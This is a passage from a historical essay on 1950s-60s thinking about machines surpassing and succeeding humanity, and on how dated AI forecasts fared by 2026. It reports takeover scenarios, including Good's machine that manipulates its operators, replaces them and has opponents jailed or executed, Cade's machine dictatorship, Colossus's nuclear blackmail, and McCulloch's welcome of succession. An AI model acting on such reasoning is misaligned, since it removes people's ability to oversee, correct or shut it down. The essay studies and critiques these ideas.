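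The scenario is also inconsistent about who is in charge. If the United Nations controls the oracle, people decide what it may do, but at the summit the machines decide to merge, and Good gave neither government a veto. The machines would therefore have made the scenario's most important decision before the United Nations received its oracle.

Good's oracles only make suggestions, which he expected people to follow if the suggestions were sensible and came in "impressive status-acquiring boxes". Eight years later, in *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good (1970) was more worried about where such advice could lead. lukeprog quotes the passage about cutting off an ultraintelligent machine's power, in which the machine recommends high pay for its operators and selects older men who are not worried about losing their jobs. After it has replaced them with robots, it has its opponents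 ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and, if necessary, imprisoned or executed. Until the robots are in place, people have to approve every step, and each recommendation might look reasonable by itself.

Good still hoped that machines could help bring peace. The abstract of the 1970 paper mentions a proposal for "press-button peace", based on computerized international cooperation, and suggests starting an association to deal with the dangers of ultraintelligent machines.

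### Cade's race between states

In *Other Worlds Than Ours* (London, 1966), C. Maxwell Cade thought that competition between states would force people to give up control. According to the extract in lukeprog's timeline, Cade expected political leaders to realise slowly that somebody could build a machine with superhuman thinking ability. Building it would take a major national effort, and a country that had made it would want to get the most out of the machine by letting it make major policy decisions.

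The leaders of a country that used a machine to make political and economic decisions would face what Cade called an "awful dilemma". Restricting the machine's information would make its decisions worse, but giving it everything would in effect surrender the country to its judgement. Somebody would build such a machine sooner or later, because a country led by a "superior, unemotional intelligence" would quickly dominate the world. The other major nations would then have to hand control to "mechanical ministers" of their own or submit to a country that already had. Cade expected the process to end in a dictatorship over the whole Earth.

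Cade's scenario fills a gap in Turing's argument, which did not explain why greater intelligence would lead to control. Cade's machines need no desire for power, because frightened governments give it to them. Butler had made a similar argument about owners who profit from better machines, but those owners might lose only a little money by refusing them, while Cade's governments risk conquest.

Two of Cade's steps are doubtful. A government can give a machine all its information without giving it the authority to act, as governments do with human advisers. Competition would make this arrangement harder to maintain, since a country that stopped to check its machine's advice might lose to one that didn't. It is also unclear that good decisions would lead to world domination so quickly. A small country would remain weak however well it was governed, at least until the machine found a way to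 make it rich or well armed.

Even if Cade was right about both, governments might not have to surrender control. Suppose that there are two rival countries, and that each values the possible outcomes as follows:

| Outcome for the country | Value |
|---|---|
| Both countries keep human control | 3 |
| Both hand control to machines | 1 |
| It keeps human control and its rival does not | 0 |
| It hands over control and its rival does not | *x* |

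If *x* is 4, each country does better by handing over control, whatever its rival does. They both do so and end up with 1 instead of 3. This is the trap that Cade described. But *x* is the value of dominating the world under the rule of one's own machine, and a country's leaders might not think of that as winning. If *x* is 2, the best choice depends on the rival. Let *p* be the chance that the rival keeps human control. Keeping control is then worth 3*p*, and handing it over is worth

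2*p* + (1 − *p*) = *p* + 1.

Keeping control is better when *p* is above one half. A treaty with reliable inspections could therefore hold in the second case. In the first, each country would still want to cheat, so the treaty would also need penalties. Cade's conclusion therefore depends on whether leaders see a machine that rules their country as their instrument or their master. His phrase "mechanical ministers" suggests an instrument, but his prediction of a dictatorship suggests a master.

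Good and Cade both expected a single machine authority over the Earth, which Good hoped for and Cade dreaded. Dennis Feltham Jones's novel *Colossus*, also from 1966, combines the two scenarios. The United States and the Soviet Union race to build superintelligent computers, and the two machines link up, much as Good had suggested. They take control of the planet by threatening to launch the nuclear missiles their makers had given them.

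### Partnership for the time being

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the American psychologist Licklider (1960) hoped that people and computers could work together as closely as the fig tree and the insect *Blastophaga grossorum*, which depend on each other to survive. Only this insect pollinates the tree, and its larvae live and feed in the tree's ovary. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, and computers would do the routine work in between.

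Licklider thought there was a great deal of this routine work. In 1957 he recorded what he did during the hours he considered work. About 85% of his "thinking" time went into getting ready to think, by looking things up, calculating and plotting graphs. Once, he needed to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech through noise, but no two of the experimenters had measured the noise in the same way. It took several hours of calculation to make their data comparable, and he then saw what he needed to know in a few seconds. He had studied only himself, and he wrote that he hoped his habits were not typical but feared they were.

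He did not expect the partnership to last. To avoid an argument with "(other) enthusiasts for artificial intelligence", he conceded "dominance in the distant future of cerebration to machines alone". He thought the partnership might last "10 or 500" years, but that those years should be intellectually the most exciting in human history. He conceded only that machines would surpass people at thinking, not that they would succeed them. He was less definite about who would be in charge afterwards, writing that people would set the goals "at least in the early years".

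Licklider's own figure suggests why the partnership might be unstable. If a computer did the routine 85% of the work in no time at all, a person would finish in 15% of the original time, and so would work

1 / 0.15 ≈ 6.7

times as fast. A still faster computer would then make no difference, because all the remaining time would be the person's. The only way to speed up the work further would be to give the computer some of the thinking. An employer in a hurry would have a reason to do this again and again, until the person did only what nobody had managed to automate. Licklider had seen this happen in some large control systems of his day, where the people who remained were there "more to help than to be helped". At that point the comparison with the fig tree no longer works, since the tree always needs its insect.

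The division between human thinking and machine routine also changes. Good recalled Max Newman suggesting in 1946 that a mathematician might use a computer as "rough paper". Good expected people and computers working closely together to do the best intellectual work until somebody built an ultraintelligent machine. He thought machines had the advantage in speed and accuracy, and people in imagination. But he noted that many chess ideas that require imagination from an amateur are routine for a master. As programmers learn to describe what masters do, they can move more of the work to the machine.

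In *The Mind of the Machine* (Playboy, 1968), Arthur C. Clarke quoted Marvin Minsky, an electrical engineering professor and AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Minsky called it "unreasonable" to think that machines could become nearly as intelligent as people and then stop, or that people would "always be able to compete with them in wit and wisdom". Whether or not people could keep some control of the machines, "assuming that we would want to", he expected the presence of superior beings to change human activities and aspirations completely.

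Minsky's first point is a good one, because human intelligence is only the level that evolution happened to reach under limits such as the size of the head, and an engineer has no reason to stop there. But machines would not necessarily pass that level quickly, or in every kind of work at once. In his remark about control, Minsky distinguishes machines that surpass humans from machines that succeed them more clearly than most writers of the period did. Clarke found the words "assuming that we would want to" ominous, and complained that studies of the social effects of computers had hardly begun to address the problem.

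### Clarke's small human population

Clarke, a British science-fiction writer, was more willing to accept the machines. In his 1962 essay "The Obsolescence of Man", he argued that tools had helped make humans what they are, and that the newest tool would succeed them. In his view, technological evolution had replaced the much slower process of biological evolution. He borrowed Nietzsche's image of man as a rope between the animal and the superhuman, and thought this was a noble purpose to have served.

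In the *Playboy* article, Clarke expected machines to improve themselves in a "chain reaction", with generations that might last only a few months. Good had written that building an ultraintelligent machine would be playing with fire, but that people had played with fire before and it had kept the other animals away. Clarke replied that this time "we may be the 'other animals'".

Clarke then asked how many people a world run by machines should contain. Zero was one possible answer, and he thought the number would probably be very low. The astronomer Fred Hoyle had once told him that the world needed no more people than one person could get to know in a lifetime, perhaps 10,000 to 100,000. Clarke allowed generously for duplication, wastage and special talents and arrived at a million. The world then had more than three billion people, so the population would have to halve between 11 and 12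 times. If every couple had one child and a generation lasted 25 years, this would take nearly three centuries, which roughly fits Clarke's own guess of "a few centuries".

Clarke also mentioned a faster way. He joked that if the machines regarded more than a million people as an epidemic, they might order euthanasia for everyone with an IQ below 150, though he hoped this would not be necessary. His two figures roughly agree, since about one person in 2,300 scores above 150 on the usual scale, or about 1.3 million in a world population of three billion.

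Hoyle's reasoning is a poor basis for such a figure because it values people only as company for others and ignores what their lives are worth to themselves. Clarke's question has the same fault, since "optimum" has no meaning until someone says what the population is for.

In the future Clarke hoped for, most people would live in mobile homes on a planet that had largely gone back to wilderness. The machines would live in the deep sea or in orbit and pursue their own aims. People and machines would have continuous but light contact, with "no areas of conflict". Clarke compared these people to the Amish of Pennsylvania, who reject much of the technology around them but still prosper. He thought the arrangement could be stable for many centuries. In the long run the machines might leave for the rest of the galaxy, and people would again have to run their own affairs.

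The Amish can live as they do because their neighbours let them. They also vote, own their land and can go to court, and the people around them value much the same things. Clarke's nomads would have none of this protection if the machines' goals were as incomprehensible as he expected. He gave no reason to think such machines would never want the land, sunlight or metals that people were using. His remark about the other animals better describes what could happen if they did.

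He was not troubled that people would have little to do. He expected that even a superior man would be unable to sell his skills, except in jobs such as gardening and fishing that need dexterity more than intelligence, and he thought trained apes might take most of those. People could still play chess against each other after all the grandmasters were machines. He saw boredom as the greatest danger and education as the remedy. He ended by suggesting that humanity's role might be to create God instead of worshipping him, after which "it will be time to play".

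### The cosmic view and McCulloch's welcome

Clarke's article also quoted *Intelligence in the Universe* (1966), by Roger MacGowan and Frederick Ordway, which said that a computer could think "in every sense of the word" if thinking was explicitly defined, a condition Clarke called "the joker". MacGowan and Ordway applied the idea of succession to other planets. They thought that a species with advanced technology would soon build intelligent machines, and that the most advanced minds in the universe were therefore likely to be artificial.

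Their reasoning depends on how long each stage lasts. If a species spends 10,000 years with advanced technology before machines replace it, the machines last 100 million years, and new species of this kind appear at a steady rate, machine civilisations will eventually outnumber biological ones by 10,000 to one. But the calculation assumes that machines regularly replace their makers, so it cannot be evidence that they will do so on Earth. Even if replacement were the rule, that would not make it good, just as people regard most deaths as losses although every living thing dies.

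Warren McCulloch, who had once suggested that evolution made human beings out of simpler robots, became friendlier over twenty years to the idea of machines succeeding humanity. On 22 September 1948, the *Brooklyn Daily Eagle* reported on him under the headline "Warns Machines May Some Day Take Over The World", reproduced in Afflictor's *Old Print Article*. Newspapers often use alarming headlines, so this one may exaggerate how worried he was.

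McCulloch was calm about the prospect of machines succeeding humanity when he was interviewed at his country home for the documentary film *The Living Machine* (1962). He said that machines might outlive humanity, and that if they did they would carry on in "the same general direction" that people would have taken, "standing on our shoulders". The interviewer objected that such machines would have no purpose once people had gone, and McCulloch replied that they would be purposeful. Asked whether anything important would be missing from the world, he said of the dinosaurs, "Weren't they important?" He was sure that humanity could not last for ever, given what astronomers knew about the sun and other stars.

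At a conference in Austria in July 1968, McCulloch said that man was about the nastiest and most destructive of the animals. If people could produce machines that had more fun than humans did, he saw no reason why the machines should not take over. The anthropologist Mary Catherine Bateson recorded the conference in her book *Our Own Metaphor*.

The argument from astronomy is weak, because the sun will not make the Earth uninhabitable for hundreds of millions of years, and people can accept that humanity will end someday while still objecting to its ending sooner. The argument from human nastiness is stronger, but it conflicts with what McCulloch had said in the film. Machines that carried on in the same direction as people might well be just as destructive, with greater abilities. To make his case, he needed machines that differed from people in the right ways, and he did not explain how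 anyone would build them.

McCulloch's argument also required machines that could have fun. In *The Living Machine*, the interviewer pointed to McCulloch's grandchildren and doubted that a machine could ever feel about its creatures as McCulloch felt about the children. McCulloch replied that his affection must depend on some mechanism. He thought that if he could describe this mechanism in a "finite and unambiguous manner", a machine could feel the same way.

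### Whether the successors would feel anything

Such a description might enable a machine to behave like a fond grandfather, but some people doubted that the machine would feel any fondness. Geoffrey Jefferson, a neurosurgeon at Manchester, had made this objection in a lecture in June 1949. He would not accept that a machine equalled a brain until it could write a sonnet or a concerto "because of thoughts and emotions felt", and know that it had written it. He denied that any mechanism could feel pleasure at its successes or grief when its valves fused. It might signal such feelings, but he called this "an easy contrivance".

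Turing replied in 1950 that, on the most extreme version of this view, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine. By the same reasoning, nobody could be sure that anyone else thinks. People avoid arguing endlessly about this by adopting "the polite convention that everyone thinks". Turing then imagined an examiner questioning a machine about a sonnet that began by comparing someone to a summer's day. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine answers that it would not scan. The examiner then suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the machine replies that nobody wants to be compared to one. Turing doubted that Jefferson would call answers like these an easy contrivance.

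Turing admitted that consciousness was mysterious, but said that people did not need to solve the mystery before deciding whether machines could think. That is a fair reply if the question is whether machines will surpass people, because a machine that argues, invents and plans better than anyone has surpassed them, whatever it feels. The reply is not enough if the question is whether a world of machines would be worth having, because consciousness is then the main issue. People also have better reasons than politeness to credit one another with feelings, since they have similar brains and origins, which a digital computer does not share.

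The philosopher Michael Scriven proposed a test for whether a robot has feelings in "The Compleat Robot" (1960), a paper that Good admitted overlooking when he wrote his own on whether an android could feel pain. Scriven suggested building a robot that could not lie, teaching it human language, including the difference between having a feeling and imitating one, and then asking it whether it had feelings. The test improves on Turing's because it rules out deliberate pretence. But the robot could still be mistaken, because it would have learned the word "pain" from people who could point only to causes and behaviour, such as burns and cries. It might sincerely apply the word to an internal state that did not hurt.

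In "Robots: Machines or Artificially Created Life?" (1964), Hilary Putnam imagined a robot with the same psychology as a human being, meaning that its inner states caused one another and its behaviour according to the same laws. He argued that people would have to decide, rather than discover, whether this robot was conscious. He preferred to call it conscious, because treating robots differently for having hard parts instead of soft ones seemed to him as silly as treating people differently for the colour of their skin. He also imagined the robots building robots of their own and having the same philosophical dispute about them.

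Putnam thought that people should consider the civil rights of robots before any robots existed to demand them, since prejudices might otherwise become political positions. A decision could settle which rights a robot has, but it is harder to believe that one could settle whether the robot is in pain, because being in pain does not seem to depend on what other people decide. Putnam's argument also applies only to robots organised like people. An ultraintelligent machine might be organised quite differently, which would make his comparison with skin colour much weaker.

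Some people argued that nobody could motivate a machine properly because it would not feel pleasure or pain. In 1962 I. J. Good answered that homing missiles already behaved as if they had motives, and that perhaps machines could feel after all. Acting as if it had motives is enough for a machine to work, but if it can also feel, its owners may have duties towards it. In 1965 Good raised the ethical questions of whether machines might suffer pain, particularly any built with chemical neurons, and whether people ought to dismantle an ultraintelligent machine once it was obsolete.

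He left both questions open, though his remark about chemical neurons suggests that he thought the material might matter, which Putnam denied. The question about dismantling would come up often, because in an intelligence explosion each machine designs a better one and soon becomes obsolete. With Clarke's generations of a few months, the owners would face the choice several times a year. They might store a complete record of the old machine instead of destroying it, much as Turing's mechanic kept a record of his machine's earlier states. It would still be unclear whether they had any duty to run it again.

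Duties to machines would also make it harder to control them. If a machine can suffer or has a claim to go on existing, switching it off at a strategic moment may wrong it. People would have to weigh that wrong against their own safety, perhaps without knowing whether the machine felt anything.

### Good's unconscious world

In 1970 Good considered what would be left if machines took over and people became "redundant and ultimately extinct". In a passage that lukeprog quotes, he wrote that the machines' society would continue in a "complex and interesting manner", but that this would be pointless if machines could not be conscious, because "there would be no one there to be interested". He called this a "zombie world" and gave it a utility of zero. He still preferred it to the many human societies in which most people had lived in misery while a few lived in luxury, because he thought the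 utility of those societies had been negative.

The comparison assumes that only conscious experience has value and that one person's happiness can make up for another's misery. It also assumes that a life can be bad enough to count as less than nothing. Suppose that a society has 100 people, of whom 95 are miserable and five live in luxury. If each miserable life counts as −1 and each luxurious life as +10, the total is

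(95 × −1) + (5 × 10) = −45,

which is below zero, as Good claimed. But if each luxurious life counted as +20, the total would be +5, and the society would be better than the zombie world. The total changes sign when one luxurious life makes up for 19 miserable ones. Good had no way to measure this, and many people would reject the whole idea of setting the luxury of a few against the misery of the rest. For them the society would be bad whatever the luxury was worth, which helps Good's conclusion but not his method.

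It is also hard to say where zero lies. Most people in wretched conditions have tried to stay alive, which suggests that they found their lives worth living. But people may also go on living because they fear death, have children to look after or hope for something better.

The hope for something better matters, because Good was careful to say that the utility of these societies was negative "while in the condition described". A miserable society can improve, but an extinct one cannot. If the society in the example stayed at −45 a year for 200 years and then rose to +10 a year for 2,000, its total would be

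(200 × −45) + (2,000 × 10) = 11,000.

The zombie world would still be at zero. Good's ranking therefore compares two conditions at a given time, and does not mean that a miserable society should welcome its replacement. It also does not support replacing a society whose total is already positive, because the move to zero would be a loss, and the loss would be greater the happier people's future would have been.

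Good's first assumption is also open to doubt. In 1903 the philosopher G. E. Moore asked readers to imagine two worlds that nobody would ever see, one beautiful and one ugly, and argued that it would still be better for the beautiful one to exist. Someone who agrees with Moore could say that the machines' society has some value for its complexity, even if nobody is interested in it. Most people will find Good's view easier to accept, because it is hard to say for whom the unseen beautiful world would be better.

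The value of zero also depends on the machines having no feelings, and Good wrote only of what would follow "if machines cannot be conscious". Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that they are conscious. If they would then have happy lives worth 1,000 in total, the expected value of their world is 100, and McCulloch might be right to welcome them. If their lives would instead be worth −1,000, the expected value is −100, which is worse than the −45 of the miserable human society. A world without people is therefore as safe a choice as Good's arithmetic suggests only if it is certain that the machines feel nothing.

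The same arithmetic would give a positive total for the future Butler feared if the machines kept people as contented as well-treated horses. Good's method would then rank this world above both the zombie world and the miserable societies of the past, even though people no longer governed themselves, because that loss would not lower the total. Anyone who shares Butler's horror has to believe that people can lose something important without feeling any worse.

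## Dated forecasts and what came of them

Turing, Good and several of their contemporaries also predicted when machines would reach human ability, and most of their dates have passed. People often quote these forecasts to show how naive early computer scientists were. Some of the quotations are inaccurate, and one of the most famous is probably invented.

### What the forecasters wrote

Turing's best-known forecast concerned the imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to say which is which. In 1950 he believed that in about fifty years a computer with about 10⁹ binary digits of storage would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes.

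In the 1952 BBC discussion *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?*, Newman asked Turing about a harder version of the imitation game, with "no questions barred". Turing answered that it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance. IEEE Spectrum uses this answer to dismiss as a myth the idea that he expected a machine to pass his test around 2000. The two forecasts are compatible, because the one for 2000 only required a machine to fool three people in ten for five minutes, which it might do long before it could survive unlimited questioning.

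Herbert Simon set a much shorter deadline of ten years for four predictions, about chess, mathematics, music and psychology. They appeared in Simon and Newell's *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), the text of an address Simon gave on 14 November 1957, so the ten years ended in November 1967. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes all four. Simon based them on programs such as the Logic Theorist, one that learned to tell the letter A from the letter O, and one at the University of Illinois that composed music using what he believed were Palestrina's rules of counterpoint. He warned his audience that such programs were "still very few".

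Good changed his date several times. Luke Muehlhauser, who also wrote the Less Wrong timeline as lukeprog, went back to the original texts for *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (2016). In 1959 Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which put it between about 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he gave 1978 as the date for the explosion in science that such machines would start, and put the cost at 10^(8.7 ± 1.0) dollars, or about $500 million, with a range from $50 million to $5 billion. In 1965 he thought it "more probable than not" that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. By 1970 his estimate was "c. 1994 ± 10", with a central date 16 years later than the one he gave in 1962.

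Simon also wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do". People often date this to 1965, when he reprinted it. Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because the same passage says that people would keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, including work in rough surroundings and face-to-face service. But people can have a comparative advantage without being better than machines at anything. Suppose that in a day a machine can balance 100 accounts or plant ten trees, while a person can balance one account or plant one tree. The machine gives up ten accounts for each tree it plants, and the person gives up only one, so it makes sense for the person to plant the trees even though the machine is better at both jobs. Simon's prediction that people would keep some jobs therefore does not weaken his claim about what machines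 would be able to do.

Marvin Minsky may never have made the forecast for which he is most quoted. In 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach reported in *Life* that Minsky expected a machine with average human intelligence "in from three to eight years". Minsky denied it at once and later called the quotation "made up". In the same article, Darrach called Turing "Ronald" and described a robot travelling about the Moon for months when, according to one historian, it could barely get down a straight corridor. Minsky's own writing is a safer guide to his views. In 1961 he wrote that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime", and in 1967 that the problem of artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

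The table leaves out the *Life* quotation and gives each outcome as of December 2026.

| Forecaster and year | Claim | Date named | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | A computer with 10⁹ digits of storage fools interrogators 30% of the time after five minutes | About 2000 | Late; happened by 2025 at the latest |
| Turing, 1952 | A machine has a chance with "no questions barred" | 2052 or later | Not yet due; may prove too cautious |
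| Simon and Newell, 1957 | A computer is world chess champion, unless the rules bar it | 1967 | A computer beat the champion in 1997 |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | A computer discovers and proves an important new theorem | 1967 | Late; beyond dispute by 2026 |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | A computer writes music that critics find of considerable aesthetic value | 1967 | Late; critics still disagree |
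| Simon and Newell, 1957 | Most psychological theories are programs or statements about programs | 1967 | Has not happened |
| Good, 1959 | A really useful artificial brain | 1972 to 1989 | Late |
| Wiener's friends, 1960 | A machine plays master chess | 1970 to 1985 | On time, in 1983 |
| Simon, 1960 | Machines can do any work a man can do | 1980 | Has not happened |
| Good, 1962 | Machines start an explosion in science | 1978 | Late at best |
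| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, "more probable than not" | By 2000 | Has not happened |
| Minsky, 1967 | Artificial intelligence "substantially solved" | Within a generation, or by the 1990s | Late at best |
| Good, 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | 1984 to 2004 | Has not happened |

### The imitation game in 2025

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California, San Diego, ran Turing's game with modern language models. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), they describe about 1,000 games played by nearly 300 students and online recruits. Each interrogator chatted by text with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then chose which one was human. An interrogator guessing at random would choose the machine half the time.

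When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a shy young person who knew internet slang, interrogators chose it as the human 73% of the time. Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B scored 56% with the same instructions. Without the persona, the two models scored 36% and 38%, which is worse than chance but still enough to meet Turing's 1950 forecast. The older GPT-4o scored 21%, and ELIZA, a 1960s program that mostly turned people's remarks into questions, scored 23%.

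Turing's 30% was a modest threshold, since ELIZA, a simple program that appeared sixteen years after his paper, gets most of the way to it, at least when interrogators have only five minutes. In 2014 a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy convinced a third of the judges at an event in London that it was human, and the organisers announced that it had passed the test. Critics rejected this, partly because judges expect a foreign child to make mistakes and miss references. But Turing had said that the machine was "permitted all sorts of tricks", including, according to IEEE Spectrum, pretending to be a foreigner. Depending on which result one accepts, his forecast came true 14 to 25 years late.

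His 1952 answer is harder to judge because, although Jones and Bergen let people ask what they liked, a typical game had only about eight messages and the interrogators were not experts on machines. If a model could do as well against people who had hours to question it and knew its weaknesses, Turing's forecast would have been several decades too late.

Turing also predicted in 1950 that by the end of the century people would be able to speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". People now often say that chatbots think, but others still dispute it.

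### Chess, theorems and music

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in May 1997. Simon and Newell had forecast this within ten years, but it took nearly forty. They also expected the winning program to rely mainly on rules of thumb like those of human experts, but Deep Blue relied heavily on speed, examining about 200 million positions a second.

The forecast that Wiener passed on from friends working on chess programs was much more accurate. They expected machines to play master-level chess in 10 to 25 years, and in 1983 Belle, a machine built at Bell Labs, earned the title of master from the US Chess Federation. Their goal was easier and clearly defined, and they gave a range. Wiener declined to make a prediction because he was not a chess expert.

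Chess also turned out to matter less than people had expected. According to a history of the field quoted by Muehlhauser, the first researchers believed that whoever understood the essence of great chess would have understood the core of human intelligence. Deep Blue could only play chess, so even a perfect forecast of its victory would have been little help in predicting when machines would match people at anything else.

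When the prediction about theorems came true depends on what counts as an important theorem. In 1996 a program by William McCune proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s that few people outside the subject had heard of. The results of 2026 were well known outside mathematics. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), a Less Wrong user called djbinder counted the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics and found that 32 had been solved in six months, during a wave of AI results. That was more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025. One of the problems people solved with AI that autumn was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers.

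It is less clear whether Simon and Newell's musical prediction came true. In 1997 an audience at the University of Oregon mistook a piece by David Cope's composing program for Bach, but critics have never agreed whether skilful imitation has much aesthetic value.

### Counting neurons

Turing and Good both started from the size of the brain. In his 1947 lecture, Turing put the brain's memory at about 10¹⁰ binary digits, according to KubeDojo's *The Imitation Game*. The planned ACE computer would have about 200,000, which he thought was "probably comparable with the memory capacity of a minnow". The 10⁹ digits he specified for the imitation game were a tenth of his figure for the brain.

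Good explained his 1962 cost estimate in a similar way. The cortex has some ten billion neurons, so his central figure of $500 million works out to five cents a neuron. He added that this might be too high, since one fast component might do the work of many neurons.

The hardware arrived more or less when Turing needed it. His 10⁹ binary digits are 125 megabytes, about as much as the fast memory of a good desktop computer in 2000. But nobody had a program that could use it to play the game well. LLaMa-3.1-405B consists of 405 billion adjustable numbers. At 16 binary digits each, storing them takes

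405 × 10⁹ × 16 ≈ 6.5 × 10¹² digits,

or about 6,500 times Turing's figure. If the storage that people can afford doubles every two years, growing by a factor of 6,500 takes 12.7 doublings, or about 25 years. Starting from 2000, this leads to 2025.

The match is partly luck. Nobody has shown that a program needs to be this large to play the game, and the chatbot that posed as a Ukrainian boy was tiny by comparison. The calculation does show that, under steady exponential growth, even a huge mistake about hardware changes the forecast date fairly little. If Good's number of connections was wrong by a factor of 100, his date would be off by only about 13 years.

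The missing program was a bigger problem, because no comparable trend showed when somebody would find it. In a 1961 discussion that Muehlhauser quotes, Minsky said that an IBM 704 with more memory might still be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas, though he doubted it. A 2015 smartphone is about 2.9 million times as fast as that machine. At the same event, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, in effect answered all such estimates by saying that a computer can imitate another machine only if somebody can describe that machine exactly, and that nobody could do this for the brain.

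Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, distinguish between "grind" and "insight". People can estimate fairly well how long a job will take if it needs only money and hard work, but not when somebody will have a new idea. They give the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem whose solution nobody could date. Good and Turing treated the hardware as grind, with some success, but they also needed insights about learning. They hoped to teach the machine instead of writing the whole program, which is roughly what later developers did. But those developers needed better training methods and an enormous amount of digital text, which did not exist until people had put it on the web.

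Shannon's forecast shows that a careful person could do better at the time. He wrote in 1963 that simulated networks of neurons had at most a few thousand units, and that he did not expect spectacular results from them "within the next decade or two" without a breakthrough in brain science. He was right by a wide margin. In the same article, which Muehlhauser quotes, he judged that people would not have to deal with machines taking over for a long time, if ever.

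### Studies of past forecasts

Armstrong and Sotala used 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. They reduced each of the 95 to a single year and found that the predicted dates were often fifty years apart. Of the 62 predictions they attributed to experts, 21 (34%) placed human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. They found little support for the popular theory that people predict AI just in time to save themselves from death, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

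The most striking conclusion of Armstrong and Sotala (2012) was that experts and non-experts made indistinguishable predictions. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that this rested on a spreadsheet mistake. Armstrong and Sotala had taken one column to record whether the forecaster was an expert, but it recorded whether the prediction relied on expert authority rather than, say, a model or an argument. Good and several others therefore appeared on both sides of the comparison. Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction and noted that Grace could find the error only because he and Armstrong had published their data. By then the claim had been repeated in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh 2014).

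Armstrong then divided the predictions again by the kind of person who had made them:

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups clearly differ, though some are very small. The people trying to build general AI expected it soonest, perhaps because they knew the most about it or because optimists choose that kind of work.

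AI Impacts (2015), a research project that edited the same data, found that the six earliest forecasts were unusually optimistic, all giving a shorter wait than the median of 30 years. If each had an even chance of doing so, the probability that all six would is (1/2)⁶, or 1.6%. The project also found that surveys tended to give dates roughly ten years later than public statements by similar people. People with exciting forecasts are more likely to publish them, while a survey also reaches those who would have kept quiet.

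In the oldest survey on the question, in 1972, Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would show adult human intelligence. About 27% said within 20 years, 32% said in 20 to 50 years, and 42% said it would take longer than that. None of the people whose forecasts became famous were in the last group.

These studies contain little evidence about the founders of the field. Muehlhauser sorted 65 of the forecasts and found only five by AI scientists from before 1971. Another 18 came from a close circle of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, and 23 from a single series of interviews. He concluded that the optimism of the early years was real but that a few quotations had exaggerated it, and that someone who had studied the field for a week or so in the 1960s would probably have ended up closer to Shannon's view than to Simon's. He admitted that this was easier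 to believe in hindsight. As a reason for caution, Armstrong and colleagues argue that the Dartmouth proposal deserved more trust than an outsider such as Dreyfus by any reasonable standard available in 1956, even though Dreyfus turned out to be the better guide.

### Late forecasts and false ones

A forecast that machines will do something by a certain year can be right about what machines can do and wrong about the date. Simon and Newell's deadline for a computer to beat the chess champion passed unmet in November 1967. A critic who concluded that no computer ever would was also wrong, but had set no date by which that claim could be tested. By December 2026 machines had done most of the specific things in the table. The broad claims, such as Simon's "any work" and Good's ultraintelligent machine, remain open.

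Counting every late forecast as half right would be too generous. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, complained in 1961 about the "wonderful tendency" to discuss future things that nobody can prove will not happen. An undated claim that something is possible can never be proved wrong. The dates also mattered in practice, because a government that believed Good in 1962 would have spent the 1970s preparing for machines that were at least half a century away.

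Good's 1965 forecast should be judged less harshly than his others because he gave a probability. If he meant 60% by "more probable than not", he would have expected such forecasts to fail two times in five, so a single failure is only weak evidence of bad judgement.

More recent forecasters may have made the opposite mistake and set their dates too late. In the AI Impacts data, the median date in predictions made since 2000 was 2042, and for AI researchers outside the field of general AI it was 2051. Levermore (2023) compared a 2016 survey of experts with later progress and judged that AI had advanced faster than the experts expected at writing text and code, but more slowly at games and robotics.

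*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, reports that all its authors thought AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed its development a great deal. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate of how much AI already speeds up research at one company, which is more direct evidence than a count of neurons. But they still have to assume that the speed-up will continue and that no missing insight will block progress, as one did for Good. Their forecast date has moved closer over time, while Good's kept moving further away. They will also find out much sooner than he did whether they were right.

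## How later writers used the early texts

Most of the forecasts that named a date have expired, but people still quote the arguments behind them. Many warnings about AI today resemble those of the 1950s and 1960s, but two people can think of the same argument independently, so quotations, citations and records of collaboration are better evidence of influence than resemblance. By that standard, Good's 1965 paper had the clearest influence on later writers, mainly through a few sentences near its start.

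### Good, Kubrick and a neglected paper

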